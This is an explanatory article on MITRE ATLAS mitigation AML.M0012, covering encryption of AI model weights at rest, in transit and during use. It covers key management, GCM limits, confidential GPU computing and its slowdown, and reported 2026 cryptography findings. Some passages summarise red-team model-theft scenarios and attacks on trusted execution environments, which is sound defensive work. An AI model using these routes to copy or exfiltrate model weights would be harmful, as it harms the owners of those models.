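# MITRE ATLAS mitigation AML.M0012: encrypting AI models and artifacts

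## What the ATLAS entry says and which attacks it covers

AML.M0012, "Encrypt Sensitive Information", is an entry in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. It recommends encrypting AI models and other sensitive data so that an intruder who reaches the files cannot read them. An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights, the architecture (the plan of the calculation) and enough computing power can run the model. A thief who copies the weight files therefore gets the result of all that training.

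Encryption turns readable data into ciphertext, which looks like random bytes to anyone without the key, a short secret number that reverses the process. AES-256, a widely used cipher, uses a 256-bit key, which allows 2^256 possible keys, far more than any computer could try. Keeping an encrypted model secret therefore depends on protecting a 32-byte key, even if the model fills hundreds of gigabytes.

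Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest sits on a disk or in a backup, data in transit moves over a network, and data in use is what a processor is working on. Encrypting stored files and network traffic is routine. Data in use is much harder to protect, because a processor normally needs unencrypted data to calculate with.

### How ATLAS is organised

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains it, modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. MITRE intends the two to complement each other. ATLAS draws on attacks observed in the real world and on demonstrations by red teams, who, with the owner's permission, attack a system to find its weaknesses.

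In release 2026.07 of the ATLAS data file, MITRE (2026) sorts attacks under sixteen tactics. A tactic is something an adversary wants to achieve, such as Exfiltration, which means getting stolen data out of the victim's network. A technique, whose ID begins with AML.T, is one way of achieving that aim. A mitigation, whose ID begins with AML.M, is a defence. The file links each mitigation to the techniques it counters, with a sentence or so explaining each link. The links are not scored for strength, so a defence that slows an attack a little is labelled "mitigates", just like one that stops it outright.

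Techniques also have a maturity label, defined in MITRE's *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident.

ATLAS refers throughout to "AI artifacts", which are models, datasets, configurations and related data that an attacker may want. MITRE uses the term loosely. In one technique it includes the telemetry that a model produces in use, and in another the software and repositories around the model.

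### One sentence of advice

The text of AML.M0012 is one sentence. MITRE advises readers to "Encrypt sensitive data such as AI models" to protect it from adversaries trying to access it. AI models are the only example. The sentence does not cover storage or transmission, which cipher to use, who should hold the keys, or what happens when the model has to run. The entry cites no references.

The rest of the record is metadata. MITRE files the entry under "Technical - Cyber", the label for ordinary computer-security measures, as opposed to "Technical - AI" (changes to the model or its data) and "Policy". It assigns the measure to three of its six phases of the AI life cycle: data preparation, model engineering and deployment. It leaves out model evaluation, which is a little odd, because a model under test is as complete as the one later deployed and a copy stolen from a test server is just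 as valuable to a thief.

AML.M0012 dates from 12 April 2023, like the rest of the first nineteen mitigations in the catalogue, and MITRE last modified it on 23 December 2025. Five others from that batch were last modified the same day, so the change was probably part of a round of editing rather than a review of encryption in particular. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than ten new mitigations from a project that began in 2024, with much of the attention on AI agents and large language models. They also report a move to monthly releases, so the wording of AML.M0012 could change at any time, but MITRE left it unchanged when it revised eleven of the original nineteen mitigations on 31 July 2026.

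Most of the practical content lies one link away. The ATLAS entry refers to M1041, an ATT&CK mitigation with the same title, and there MITRE's *Encrypt Sensitive Information* (2019) calls for protection "at rest, in transit, and during processing". Readers sometimes meet that phrase as if it described AML.M0012, but it belongs to the ATT&CK entry. M1041 goes on to five concrete measures:

- encrypting disks or files, with BitLocker on Windows or FileVault on macOS
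- encrypting network traffic, with protocols such as TLS and HTTPS
- encrypting backups with AES-256 before uploading them to cloud storage
- keeping passwords, API keys and configuration files in encrypted vaults
- encrypting databases, either whole or by column

None of the five protects data during processing. The opening line covers all three states of data but the instructions cover only the other two, so a team that follows the link from ATLAS will find no help with protecting a running model. MITRE's version for industrial control systems, *Encrypt Sensitive Information* (2019), is narrower and covers only strong encryption of data at rest. The ATLAS sentence is vague enough to fit both scopes, so neither can be assumed to apply to it. ATT&CK's text looks settled for now, since MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the notes to the October 2026 release, lists only patches to the enterprise mitigations,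 which are small fixes that don't change an entry's version number.

### The four techniques MITRE links to encryption

*Discover AI Artifacts (AML.T0007).* An intruder who is already inside searches private sources for AI artifacts and gathers information about them to choose what to steal or disrupt and to tailor later attacks. MITRE labels the technique Demonstrated. It links the mitigation to this technique because encryption can protect against attempts "to discover sensitive information".

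This applies to a file's contents but mostly not to the file itself. An intruder can still see that an encrypted model exists, where it is stored, when it was last changed and usually what it is called. Its size is also visible. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each fills about 140 gigabytes, and the encrypted copy is almost exactly the same size, so an intruder can estimate the model's scale without decrypting it. The definition of the technique also covers container registries, software repositories and "model zoos" (collections of ready-made models), and encrypting their contents does not hide them. An intruder can therefore still search for these things, but will learn less from what they find.

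In *AI Artifact Collection (AML.T0035)*, an adversary gathers models, datasets and telemetry, either to steal them or to prepare an attack on the system. MITRE labels the technique Realized because real attackers have used it. Its stated reason for recommending encryption here is "Protect machine learning artifacts with encryption", which restates the advice without explaining it.

An adversary can copy an encrypted model as easily as a plain one, but cannot run it, study it or work out from its weights which inputs will fool it. That holds only while the adversary lacks the key and cannot make the system decrypt the file. In ATT&CK's note on automated collection, MITRE acknowledges that encryption "may not stop an adversary" whose intrusion lasts a long time and who finds another way to the data. A stolen employee account with permission to open the model is one such way. The ATLAS link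 derives from the ATT&CK note but omits this caution, which applies equally to it, and so makes encryption sound more effective than the original does.

*AI Intellectual Property Theft (AML.T0048.004)* describes the economic harm. Proprietary training data is expensive to collect and label, and a company that sells access to a model loses fees when a thief can run the model for free. MITRE again labels the technique Realized and repeats the reason it gave for collection.

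The case for encryption is strongest against model theft, because the harm depends on the thief being able to use the model. A competitor who has the ciphertext but not the key has nothing to sell. However, the definition covers both taking the model's files and training an imitation on its answers to a long series of queries. Encrypting the weights doesn't prevent imitation, because the service gives the attacker its answers in readable form.

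*Discover AI Model Outputs (AML.T0063).* Some systems produce more output than their users need, such as a numerical score for every category an image classifier considered. An adversary who finds this extra output in logs or in responses from an API (the interface other programs use to query the model) can use it to look for weaknesses. ATLAS labels the technique Demonstrated, and MITRE says encrypting outputs can keep adversaries from learning sensitive information about the system or its operations.

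Encryption protects logs as it does any other stored file. It protects API responses only against an eavesdropper on the network, because if the adversary is a customer, the adversary's own computer decrypts the scores. ATLAS covers that case with a separate mitigation, AML.M0002, under which the operator withholds the scores or reports them less precisely. MITRE created the outputs technique in March 2025, almost two years after the encryption entry, so the link between them must have been added later. The link extends the entry beyond the example in its text, since an output log is neither a model nor a training set.

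### What the links leave out

MITRE does not link encryption to Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025), the theft of AI artifacts by conventional hacking, or to Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044), in which the adversary knows the model's architecture, weights and set of categories. It does link both techniques to AML.M0005, the mitigation that restricts who can access stored models and data. The file lists only the links MITRE makes, so whether it left these two out deliberately or by oversight can only be inferred.

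Leaving out exfiltration is defensible on a strict reading, because encrypted data can be moved out of a network as easily as any other data. Encryption makes the stolen data unreadable without the key, but it doesn't prevent the theft. The same reading would also exclude artifact collection, since encrypted files can be collected just as easily, yet MITRE lists encryption as a mitigation for it.

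The same inconsistency appears in ATT&CK, which is older than ATLAS. There, MITRE links M1041 to several collection techniques, including automated collection and taking data from cloud storage, email and databases. It links M1041 to only one exfiltration technique, traffic duplication, in which the adversary has network equipment send a second copy of passing traffic. Encryption clearly matters in that case because the adversary reads the traffic itself. ATLAS therefore seems to have inherited MITRE's practice of listing encryption as a defence against collecting data but, with that one exception, not against exfiltrating it. This is tolerable as a way to organize entries, but a defender who is worried about stolen weights and looks up exfiltration will not find AML.M0012 among the linked defences.

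The missing link to full model access is harder to justify. MITRE says of access control that restrictions on models and data at rest "can help prevent full model access", and encrypting the same files helps at least as much, because an adversary without the key does not know the weights. Encrypting stored files does not protect a model where it runs, on a phone or in a server's memory, which is arguably where adversaries get complete access most easily, but MITRE claims only that access control can help. The same argument applies to two other techniques that MITRE links to access control and not to encryption: white-box optimisation, which uses full access to a model to compute inputs that fool it, and verifying an attack, which an adversary can do on an offline copy. Without the key, an adversary cannot use an encrypted copy for either.

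AML.M0012 refers to ATT&CK's M1041 as its counterpart, but it also lacks links to two techniques that M1041 covers. ATLAS has its own versions of both, Data from Information Repositories (AML.T0036) and Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055). In ATT&CK, MITRE recommends encrypting databases against the first and keeping keys on separate cryptographic hardware against the second. The missing links look like oversights, since MITRE had already recommended encryption measures against both techniques in ATT&CK.

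### Neighbouring mitigations

MITRE links encryption (AML.M0012) to four attack techniques and AML.M0005 to twenty, but this gap overstates the difference between the two mitigations. Of the twenty, seven concern tampering with data and models or planting malicious ones, four concern stored system prompts and similar settings, and two concern the abuse of accounts. The other seven concern finding, stealing or exploiting a model. Encryption is relevant to all seven, though MITRE links it to only three of them.

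The table shows where MITRE places four related mitigations against the six techniques that matter most for secrecy.

| Technique | Encryption (M0012) | Access control (M0005) | Distribution (M0017) | Code signing (M0013) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discover AI Artifacts | yes | yes | no | no |
| AI Artifact Collection | yes | yes | yes | no |
| AI Intellectual Property Theft | yes | yes | yes | no |
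| Discover AI Model Outputs | yes | no | yes | no |
| Exfiltration via Cyber Means | no | yes | no | no |
| Full AI Model Access | no | yes | yes | no |

Access control (AML.M0005) is the mitigation that overlaps most with encryption, and organisations normally use the two together. With access control, an organisation sets rules on its model registries (the internal stores from which staff fetch models) and lets only approved users access training data. Those rules do not protect files that someone can reach without going through the registry, such as those on a stolen disk or in a backup left in an open storage account. Encryption protects those files if the key is stored elsewhere, but someone must still decide who may use the key.

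Code signing, AML.M0013, protects a model's integrity rather than its secrecy. A developer attaches a digital signature to a model file, and the machine that loads the file checks the signature and rejects the file if anyone has altered it since. Anyone can still read a signed model, and encrypting a model that an attacker has already sabotaged does not undo the sabotage. MITRE accordingly links signing to supply-chain attacks and manipulated models, and to none of the techniques in the table. In M1041, however, MITRE writes that encryption ensures integrity as well as confidentiality. Some forms of encryption do detect changes to the ciphertext, but they don't show who made the original file or whether it was sound.

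AML.M0017 concerns where a model is deployed. MITRE warns that putting models on edge devices (phones, cameras, sensors and other machines outside the data centre) gives attackers more opportunities, and suggests serving models from the cloud instead. The mitigation covers three of the four techniques that AML.M0012 covers. Encryption offers less protection on a device the adversary holds, because the device has to decrypt the model to run it, so the adversary also holds the key or something that can use it. Keeping the model off the device avoids this problem but requires a network connection for every query.

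## Encrypting stored and transmitted models, and who holds the key

An organisation that runs its models on its own servers or in a cloud can keep the key away from the file, which is hard to do on a phone or a camera. The usual method is envelope encryption, which uses two layers of keys:

1. The program that saves the model generates a random 32-byte data key and encrypts the model file with it.
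2. A key management system (a service that stores keys, decides who may use them and logs each use) encrypts the data key under a master key of its own. The result is a wrapped key.
3. The program stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted file and erases the plain data key.
4. When a server needs the model, it sends the wrapped key to the key management system and proves its identity. The system checks that this identity may use the master key, logs the request and returns the plain data key.
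5. The server decrypts the file.

The large file never passes through the key management system, which handles only a few dozen bytes per model. The wrapped key can be stored safely with the file and its backups because it is useless to anyone who cannot get the system to unwrap it.

For stronger protection, the master key can be kept in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally but does not release them. An intruder who takes over an account may be able to use the master key for a while but cannot copy it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers both kinds of service, and its *MLSEC02-BP01 Design data encryption and obfuscation* recommends them for machine learning, along with narrow permissions on keys, regular key rotation and monitoring of access. Most of that guidance concerns personal data, and only one of its ten steps deals with model files.

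Rotating the master key limits how much a leaked master key can decrypt, but it doesn't change the data key of an existing model file. A thief who already has the file and its data key can still decrypt the model.

### A one-terabyte example

AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so software needs a procedure, called a mode, to encrypt a whole file. A common choice is Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), which Dworkin (2007) set out for NIST, the American standards institute, in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*. In GCM, AES encrypts successive values of a counter, and the software combines the results with the file bit by bit. GCM also computes a short tag from the ciphertext and the key. On decryption, the software recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the two tags differ.

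This combination of secrecy and tamper detection is called authenticated encryption. The authentication tag matters for models because, without it, flipping a bit of the ciphertext in counter mode flips the same bit of the decrypted file. An attacker who knew the file's layout could change specific weights without the key.

Take a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, which makes a file of 10^12 bytes, or 1 TB. GCM's counter is 32 bits long, and one operation can encrypt at most 2^32 − 2 blocks of 16 bytes:

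(2^32 − 2) × 16 = 2^36 − 32 = 68,719,476,704 bytes

That is about 68.7 GB. Section 5.2.1.1 of NIST's specification gives the same limit in bits, 2^39 − 256. Brian Smith quoted that figure in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2017) to point out that RFC 5116, an internet specification for authenticated encryption, set the limit one byte too high.

Dividing 10^12 bytes by the limit gives 14.55, so the file needs at least 15 separately encrypted pieces. (A binary terabyte, 2^40 bytes, needs 17, because 16 full pieces fall 512 bytes short.) In practice, software usually uses much smaller pieces, because it should check each piece's tag before using the contents, and 68.7 GB is a lot to hold unchecked. At one megabyte per piece, the file has a million pieces.

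Software that encrypts a file in pieces must give each piece its own initialisation vector, a value that must never repeat under the same key. If two pieces share one, an attacker can combine their ciphertexts so that the encryption cancels out, leaving a mixture of the two plaintexts. The software must also authenticate each piece's position and the total number of pieces. Otherwise an attacker could reorder the pieces, or drop the last few, and every remaining authentication tag would still be valid.

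Programs that choose initialisation vectors at random should stop at 2^32 operations per key, about 4.3 billion, to keep the chance of repeating a vector negligible. Encrypting one model takes far fewer operations. A cloud service that uses one master key for many requests might reach the limit, so AWS derives a fresh key for each encryption from the master key and a 128-bit random number. NIST has asked for public comments on endorsing a similar method as part of a planned revision of GCM for very high-throughput uses.

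The same 32-byte data key decrypts every piece. Copying the file over a one-gigabit connection takes more than two hours and may well set off an alarm, but the key is only 64 hexadecimal characters, short enough to write down. Giving each piece its own data key would change little if the same master key wrapped them all, since anyone allowed to unwrap one data key could unwrap the rest.

### Protecting a transfer with TLS

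TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, protects a model as it travels between two machines. The machines begin with a public-key exchange. Each sends the other a value, and both then compute the same secret, which an eavesdropper who sees both values cannot compute. The server also signs part of the exchange to prove it is the machine named in its certificate. Both sides then derive symmetric keys from the secret and use them to encrypt the traffic with an authenticated cipher, often AES-GCM.

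A participant in the GitHub discussion *AEAD encryption limitations* notes that TLS caps messages at 16 KB and changes keys during a connection. TLS therefore sends the 1 TB model as about 61 million messages, each with its own tag, and none of them reaches GCM's limit on a single operation.

TLS protects the file only as far as the machine where the connection ends. The receiver then has a plain model, unless the sender encrypted it beforehand, in which case the receiver has ciphertext and still needs the data key. In many data centres the connection ends at a load balancer, a machine that distributes incoming requests, and traffic from there to the storage server is unencrypted unless the operator secures it separately.

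### Which attackers encryption stops

How well encryption protects a model depends largely on who encrypts it. The table compares two cases: the storage system encrypts its own disks, or the owner encrypts the file before storing it and keeps the key in a separate system.

| Attacker | Storage system encrypts its disks | Owner encrypts the file, key held elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen disk | stopped | stopped |
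| Eavesdropper on a transfer | stopped only by TLS | stopped, even without TLS |
| Stranger reading a misconfigured store | not stopped | stopped |
| Intruder with credentials for the store only | not stopped | stopped |
| Intruder with credentials for the store and the key | not stopped | not stopped |
| Insider with permission to use the key | not stopped | not stopped, but logged |
| Intruder on a server that already holds the key | not stopped | not stopped |

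A thief who removes an encrypted disk from a server gets only ciphertext, but one who takes the whole server may also get the means to decrypt it. A server that restarts without anyone typing a password has to get its disk key from somewhere, often a chip on its own circuit board.

More organisations overlook misconfigured stores, because they can truthfully report that the data is encrypted at rest. But the store automatically decrypts each file for any reader its access rules permit, so if those rules permit everyone, anyone can download the unencrypted model.

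Attackers can use stolen credentials to steal models. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes attacks that he and his colleagues at IBM's X-Force Red have carried out to test clients' defences. In one scenario, the attacker finds a company's AWS credentials in a public GitLab account. Read-only access to the storage service and to SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform, is enough to list the registered models and download all their files. If the owner had encrypted those files under a key with its own list of permitted users, the attacker would have obtained only ciphertext, unless the stolen account was also on that list.

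In another of Hawkins's scenarios, the attacker gains access to a data scientist's workstation, takes cloud platform credentials from it, and finds the model registry password in plain text in a notebook there. Data scientists load models as part of their job, so their accounts tend to have decryption rights, and a key management system cannot distinguish the employee from someone else using the account.

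Encryption also does little to stop an insider who can unwrap the key. Investigators can later see from the log which account unwrapped it and when, but a single request unlocks the whole terabyte-sized model and looks like any other loading of it. Organisations can require a second person's approval or restrict unwrapping to particular servers. Both measures make theft harder, but they are access controls on the key rather than encryption.

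An intruder who fully controls a server running the model can read the decrypted weights from memory without attacking AES or the key management system. Releasing the key only to attested hardware, which has proved what software it is running, is meant to reduce this risk.

### Exposed container registries: AML.CS0028

ATLAS case study AML.CS0028 shows how much the choice between the two kinds of encryption can matter. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 container registries exposed on the internet. These registries store images, which are packages holding a program and everything it needs to run, sometimes including an AI model. The images contained more than 1,000 models, which anyone could download without logging in.

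Disk encryption by the registry would have made no difference, because the registry software reads its disks in decrypted form and sends the result to anyone who requests it, and this registry required no password. TLS would not have helped either, because it would only have protected the model on its way to the stranger's computer.

Suppose instead that each owner had encrypted the model before building it into the image and kept the master key in a separate key management system. A stranger could still have downloaded the image, seen that it held a large encrypted file and copied the wrapped key, but could not have unwrapped it. The owner's production server would have downloaded the same image, authenticated to the key management system and loaded the model as usual.

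This works only if the image contains neither the unencrypted data key nor a password for the key management system. Developers leave these secrets in images, and deleting them later may not help, because an image consists of layers and a file deleted in one layer can remain readable in the layer below.

Requiring a login would also have kept these strangers out, with less effort. Encrypting the model as well adds protection because a stranger could then use it only if the owner made two separate mistakes, one with the registry and one with the key.

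### What the 2026 cryptography results change

All of this assumes that the cryptography is secure. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer public-key algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. They do not name the affected algorithms, so readers cannot tell from the statement alone whether AES is among them.

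Outside cryptographers have tried to infer more from an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published on 2 December. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, examined the list of algorithms the agency tells operators to search for in their systems. The list includes every elliptic curve used for key exchange except the larger P-384 and P-521, but omits RSA, an older public-key algorithm. He concludes that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Two of these, P-256 and X25519, secure most connections that have not yet moved to post-quantum key exchange, so his inference is directly relevant to model transfers.

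Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect the same choices with or without a new attack. Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), leans towards Valsorda's reading but says the risk is unknown. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) also reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusts that P-256 was broken, though Schneier warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Hurst's objection weakens the inference from the list, but the remaining evidence is enough to treat 256-bit curves as suspect, though not to say how difficult an attack would be.

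The most direct evidence on AES comes from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), which describes a new attack on a version of AES-128 shortened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer JP Aumasson saw "no threat to AES" and thought it perhaps more significant that Claude had found nothing stronger. None of these cryptographers gives a reason to stop encrypting stored models with AES-256.

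A weak key exchange could still expose a stored model, because the key management system normally returns the plaintext data key over TLS. Someone who recorded that connection and later broke its key exchange would have the 32-byte key that decrypts every copy of the file, without having to break AES.

The harm from later decryption depends on how long the model stays valuable. Bellovin points out that the NSA, unlike most people, has secrets to keep for 75 years or more. A company whose model will be obsolete in two years loses little if someone decrypts it in twenty, but if Valsorda is right, decryption could come much sooner. Valsorda advises moving TLS connections to X25519MLKEM768, which combines X25519 with ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum method for key exchange, so that an attacker has to break both. Combining them also partly addresses the concern of Schneier (2026), who wrote in *NSA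 Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the agency's advice surprised him because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that Anthropic released four papers on 30 November. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and its companion signature standard. Such an attack would take far more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and the other three papers support the security of this family of algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses in their December statement are unrelated to these papers. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

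## Protecting weights while the model runs

A processor answers a query by multiplying numbers derived from the user's text by the model's weights, layer after layer. Multiplying by AES ciphertext would produce noise, so an ordinary server decrypts the model when the service starts and keeps the decrypted weights in memory until the service stops, which may be months later.

Most large models run on GPUs, which read the weights from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package as the processor. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, tested GPUs with no special protection and reconstructed up to 11 GB of a language model from a raw copy of this memory in about eight hours. They assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture and had one correct answer to test against.

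### How confidential computing releases a key

Confidential computing reduces the number of people who can read that memory. The model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. The model's owner releases the key only to a TEE that has shown what it is running. NVIDIA's GPUs can do this only alongside a CPU that has its own TEE, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe how the parts fit together:

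1. The cloud operator starts a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the CPU encrypts under a key that the operator never holds. The CPU records a hash, or short fingerprint, of the software it loads.
2. The GPU restarts in confidential mode. It runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, blocks the host machine from its protected memory, and agrees on session keys with the driver inside the virtual machine.
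3. The CPU and GPU each sign an attestation, a statement of which chip and software are running. The GPU's signing key derives from a secret that NVIDIA burns into the chip during manufacture.
4. The key holder, usually an automated service, checks the signatures, makes sure nobody has revoked the certificates, and compares the fingerprints with the values it expects. If everything matches, it sends the model's key to the virtual machine.
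5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory, encrypts them again under the session keys and passes them to the GPU, which decrypts them into its own memory.

The check normally happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

Gu and colleagues tested how well the second step works by reading every control-register address that an H100 GPU presents to its host. Confidential mode cut the share of addresses that returned a non-zero value from 7.94% to 0.02%. That still left 1,042 readable fields, and the researchers asked NVIDIA what they are for.

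Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is secure. An intruder who exploits a bug in the attested virtual machine can read the weights inside the protected region. An administrator may be able to get in without a bug. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) notes that an administrator of Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage their servers, can open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and act as its most privileged user. The paper's system therefore attests the AI application separately and gives the key only to that application. It also disables the functions that would let an administrator dump the virtual machine's memory.

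### Where the weights are still plaintext

How much is protected depends on the GPU generation. The table covers NVIDIA's data-centre chips from the two generations that customers can already rent in confidential mode.

| Location | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | encrypted | encrypted |
| Link between CPU and GPU | encrypted | encrypted |
| NVLink, between GPUs | plaintext | encrypted |
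| GPU memory (HBM) | plaintext, with access control | probably the same, but sources disagree |
| Calculating units | plaintext | plaintext |

Hopper GPUs store weights unencrypted in their memory and protect that memory by blocking requests from outside. The NVLink entry describes the mode that joins eight Hopper GPUs in one confidential virtual machine.

Published accounts conflict on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the B100 introduced HBM encryption. That claim did not come from a test, because no cloud provider then offered the chip in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also write that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. But they did not audit security, and their list of what the hardware encrypts includes the CPU link,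 the command channel and NVLink, but not HBM. Jain and colleagues say that HBM holds plaintext on both generations because encrypting it would slow every read.

Part of the confusion may come from the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with external memory chips. According to NVIDIA's release notes, it encrypts the traffic to those chips. The B200 and B300 seem more likely to leave data in memory as plaintext than to encrypt it, and a model owner should assume plaintext unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise.

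Sharing a package with the processor gives plaintext HBM some physical protection. A thief would have to open the package to tap the memory, and Gu and colleagues say this carries a high chance of destroying the chip. NVIDIA says confidential mode is not meant to withstand such sophisticated physical attacks.

The next generation, Rubin, extends the protected area. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, one Vera Rubin NVL72 rack forms a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA says the system "protects" GPU memory, which could mean encryption or access control. Traffic between racks is outside the domain, so a company that splits a model across several racks has to encrypt that traffic itself.

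### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai made the most thorough measurements on Blackwell. They ran each workload on one server with eight B200 GPUs, first with confidential computing on and then with it off, using the same disks and GPUs. They restarted the machine between runs because an early run without a restart had shown a 16% loss on a workload that really loses 2%.

| Workload | Throughput lost |
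|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software | under 1% |
| Four GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model | about 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, same model | about 3% |
| One GPU, unpatched software, 8-billion-parameter model | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The GPU calculates at full speed in confidential mode, and nearly all the slowdown comes from communication. Each command from the CPU to the GPU travels over an encrypted channel and takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the software issued about 185 commands for each step of text generation. The extra 12 microseconds or so per command added more than 2 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5, and output fell by a third. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay. In a synthetic test, bundling a whole step reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

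Traffic between GPUs accounts for the rest. NVLink encryption reduces the speed at which GPUs combine their results by about 10%, and no software patch removes this slowdown. The eight-GPU service lost about 14% of its throughput when answers were 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), but only a few per cent at 2,048 tokens. Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange results constantly.

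Loading is much slower too. In one test, data moved to the GPU at 3.5 GB a second instead of 51.6, so a 100 GB model would take about 29 seconds to load rather than two. This delay matters little for a service that starts once and runs for weeks.

NVIDIA measured throughput losses between 1.0% and 7.5% in its own test of a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs. The company advertises "98% of performance", which fits its better results but not its worst.

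Figures for the older chips vary more widely. In early H100 benchmarks, the loss was under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. On an H200, the H100's successor, Schambach and colleagues measured a throughput overhead of 62.8% for an 8-billion-parameter model handling one request at a time, falling to 35.0% at 64 requests. A small model finishes each step quickly, so a fixed delay takes up more of the total time. The Blackwell results suggest that software settings could explain much of the remaining gap. For a large model on current hardware with patched software, speed is no longer a strong reason to leave confidential mode off.

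### Scrambling the layout of GPU memory

Many GPUs in service lack confidential mode or run without it. Jain and colleagues built CloakLM to make a stolen copy of these GPUs' memory harder to use. Serving software normally places weights in long unbroken stretches of memory, in the order in which the model uses them, so a thief can work out where each layer begins and ends. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters them across physical memory in 2 MB pages, and periodically reshuffles the pages. It also fills idle capacity on the CPU–GPU link with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone copying data out over the link.

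For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the share of memory laid out contiguously fell from 91.41% to 2.38%. Given the same eight hours, the reconstruction that had recovered 11 GB on an unprotected system failed on a 64 MB model. A shuffle took 1.5 to 3 seconds, and the researchers measured no slowdown in normal use. They tested on L40S GPUs with models of up to 30 billion parameters.

The stated aim, "cost imposition, not secrecy", is a fair description because every weight is still in memory as plaintext, and an intruder who controls the server's software can read the map that puts the pages back in order. The test is also less decisive than it looks, because the attack only tried different page orders, checking whether the model gave the right answer. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10^35 ways, so blind search was bound to fail. But each page still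 holds about a million weights in their original sequence (at two bytes each), and a patient attacker might find patterns in them that show which pages belong together, whereas AES encryption would leave no such patterns.

### Keeping control on someone else's hardware

Some customers want to run a developer's model on their own servers, where only a contract protects the weights. In September 2026 the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this situation. The developer signs a list of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's hardware proves that it meets them. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the customer's machine requests a single-use challenge from a key broker and includes it in a new attestation, so that nobody can reuse an old one. If the attestation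 passes, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only the attested running program can decrypt it.

The developer can withdraw access later, although withdrawal presumably cannot recall weights that someone has already copied out.

The public demonstration runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary Python program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, so it does not show that the exchange works on real chips. The accompanying 91 tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers. A developer considering the standard would need to repeat that test on the machines the customer plans to use.

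Phones, cameras and similar devices often have to work offline, where they can't request a key from a key broker. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that stores a secret in the device's fuses, where only Arm TrustZone, the TEE on many Arm processors, can read it. The device receives an encrypted model and decrypts it only inside TrustZone, so an attacker who takes over the main operating system sees ciphertext. The prototype ran a small model that recognises handwritten digits, and the paper reports 6% extra delay for running unaltered models this way. The design's threat model excludes invasive physical attacks, a serious gap for a device the attacker may own.

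### Attacks on trusted execution environments

The protections above depend on attestation keys staying inside the chips. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts these keys. It requires physical access to the server and equipment that, according to The Hacker News (2025), costs less than $1,000. The researchers extracted cryptographic keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines.

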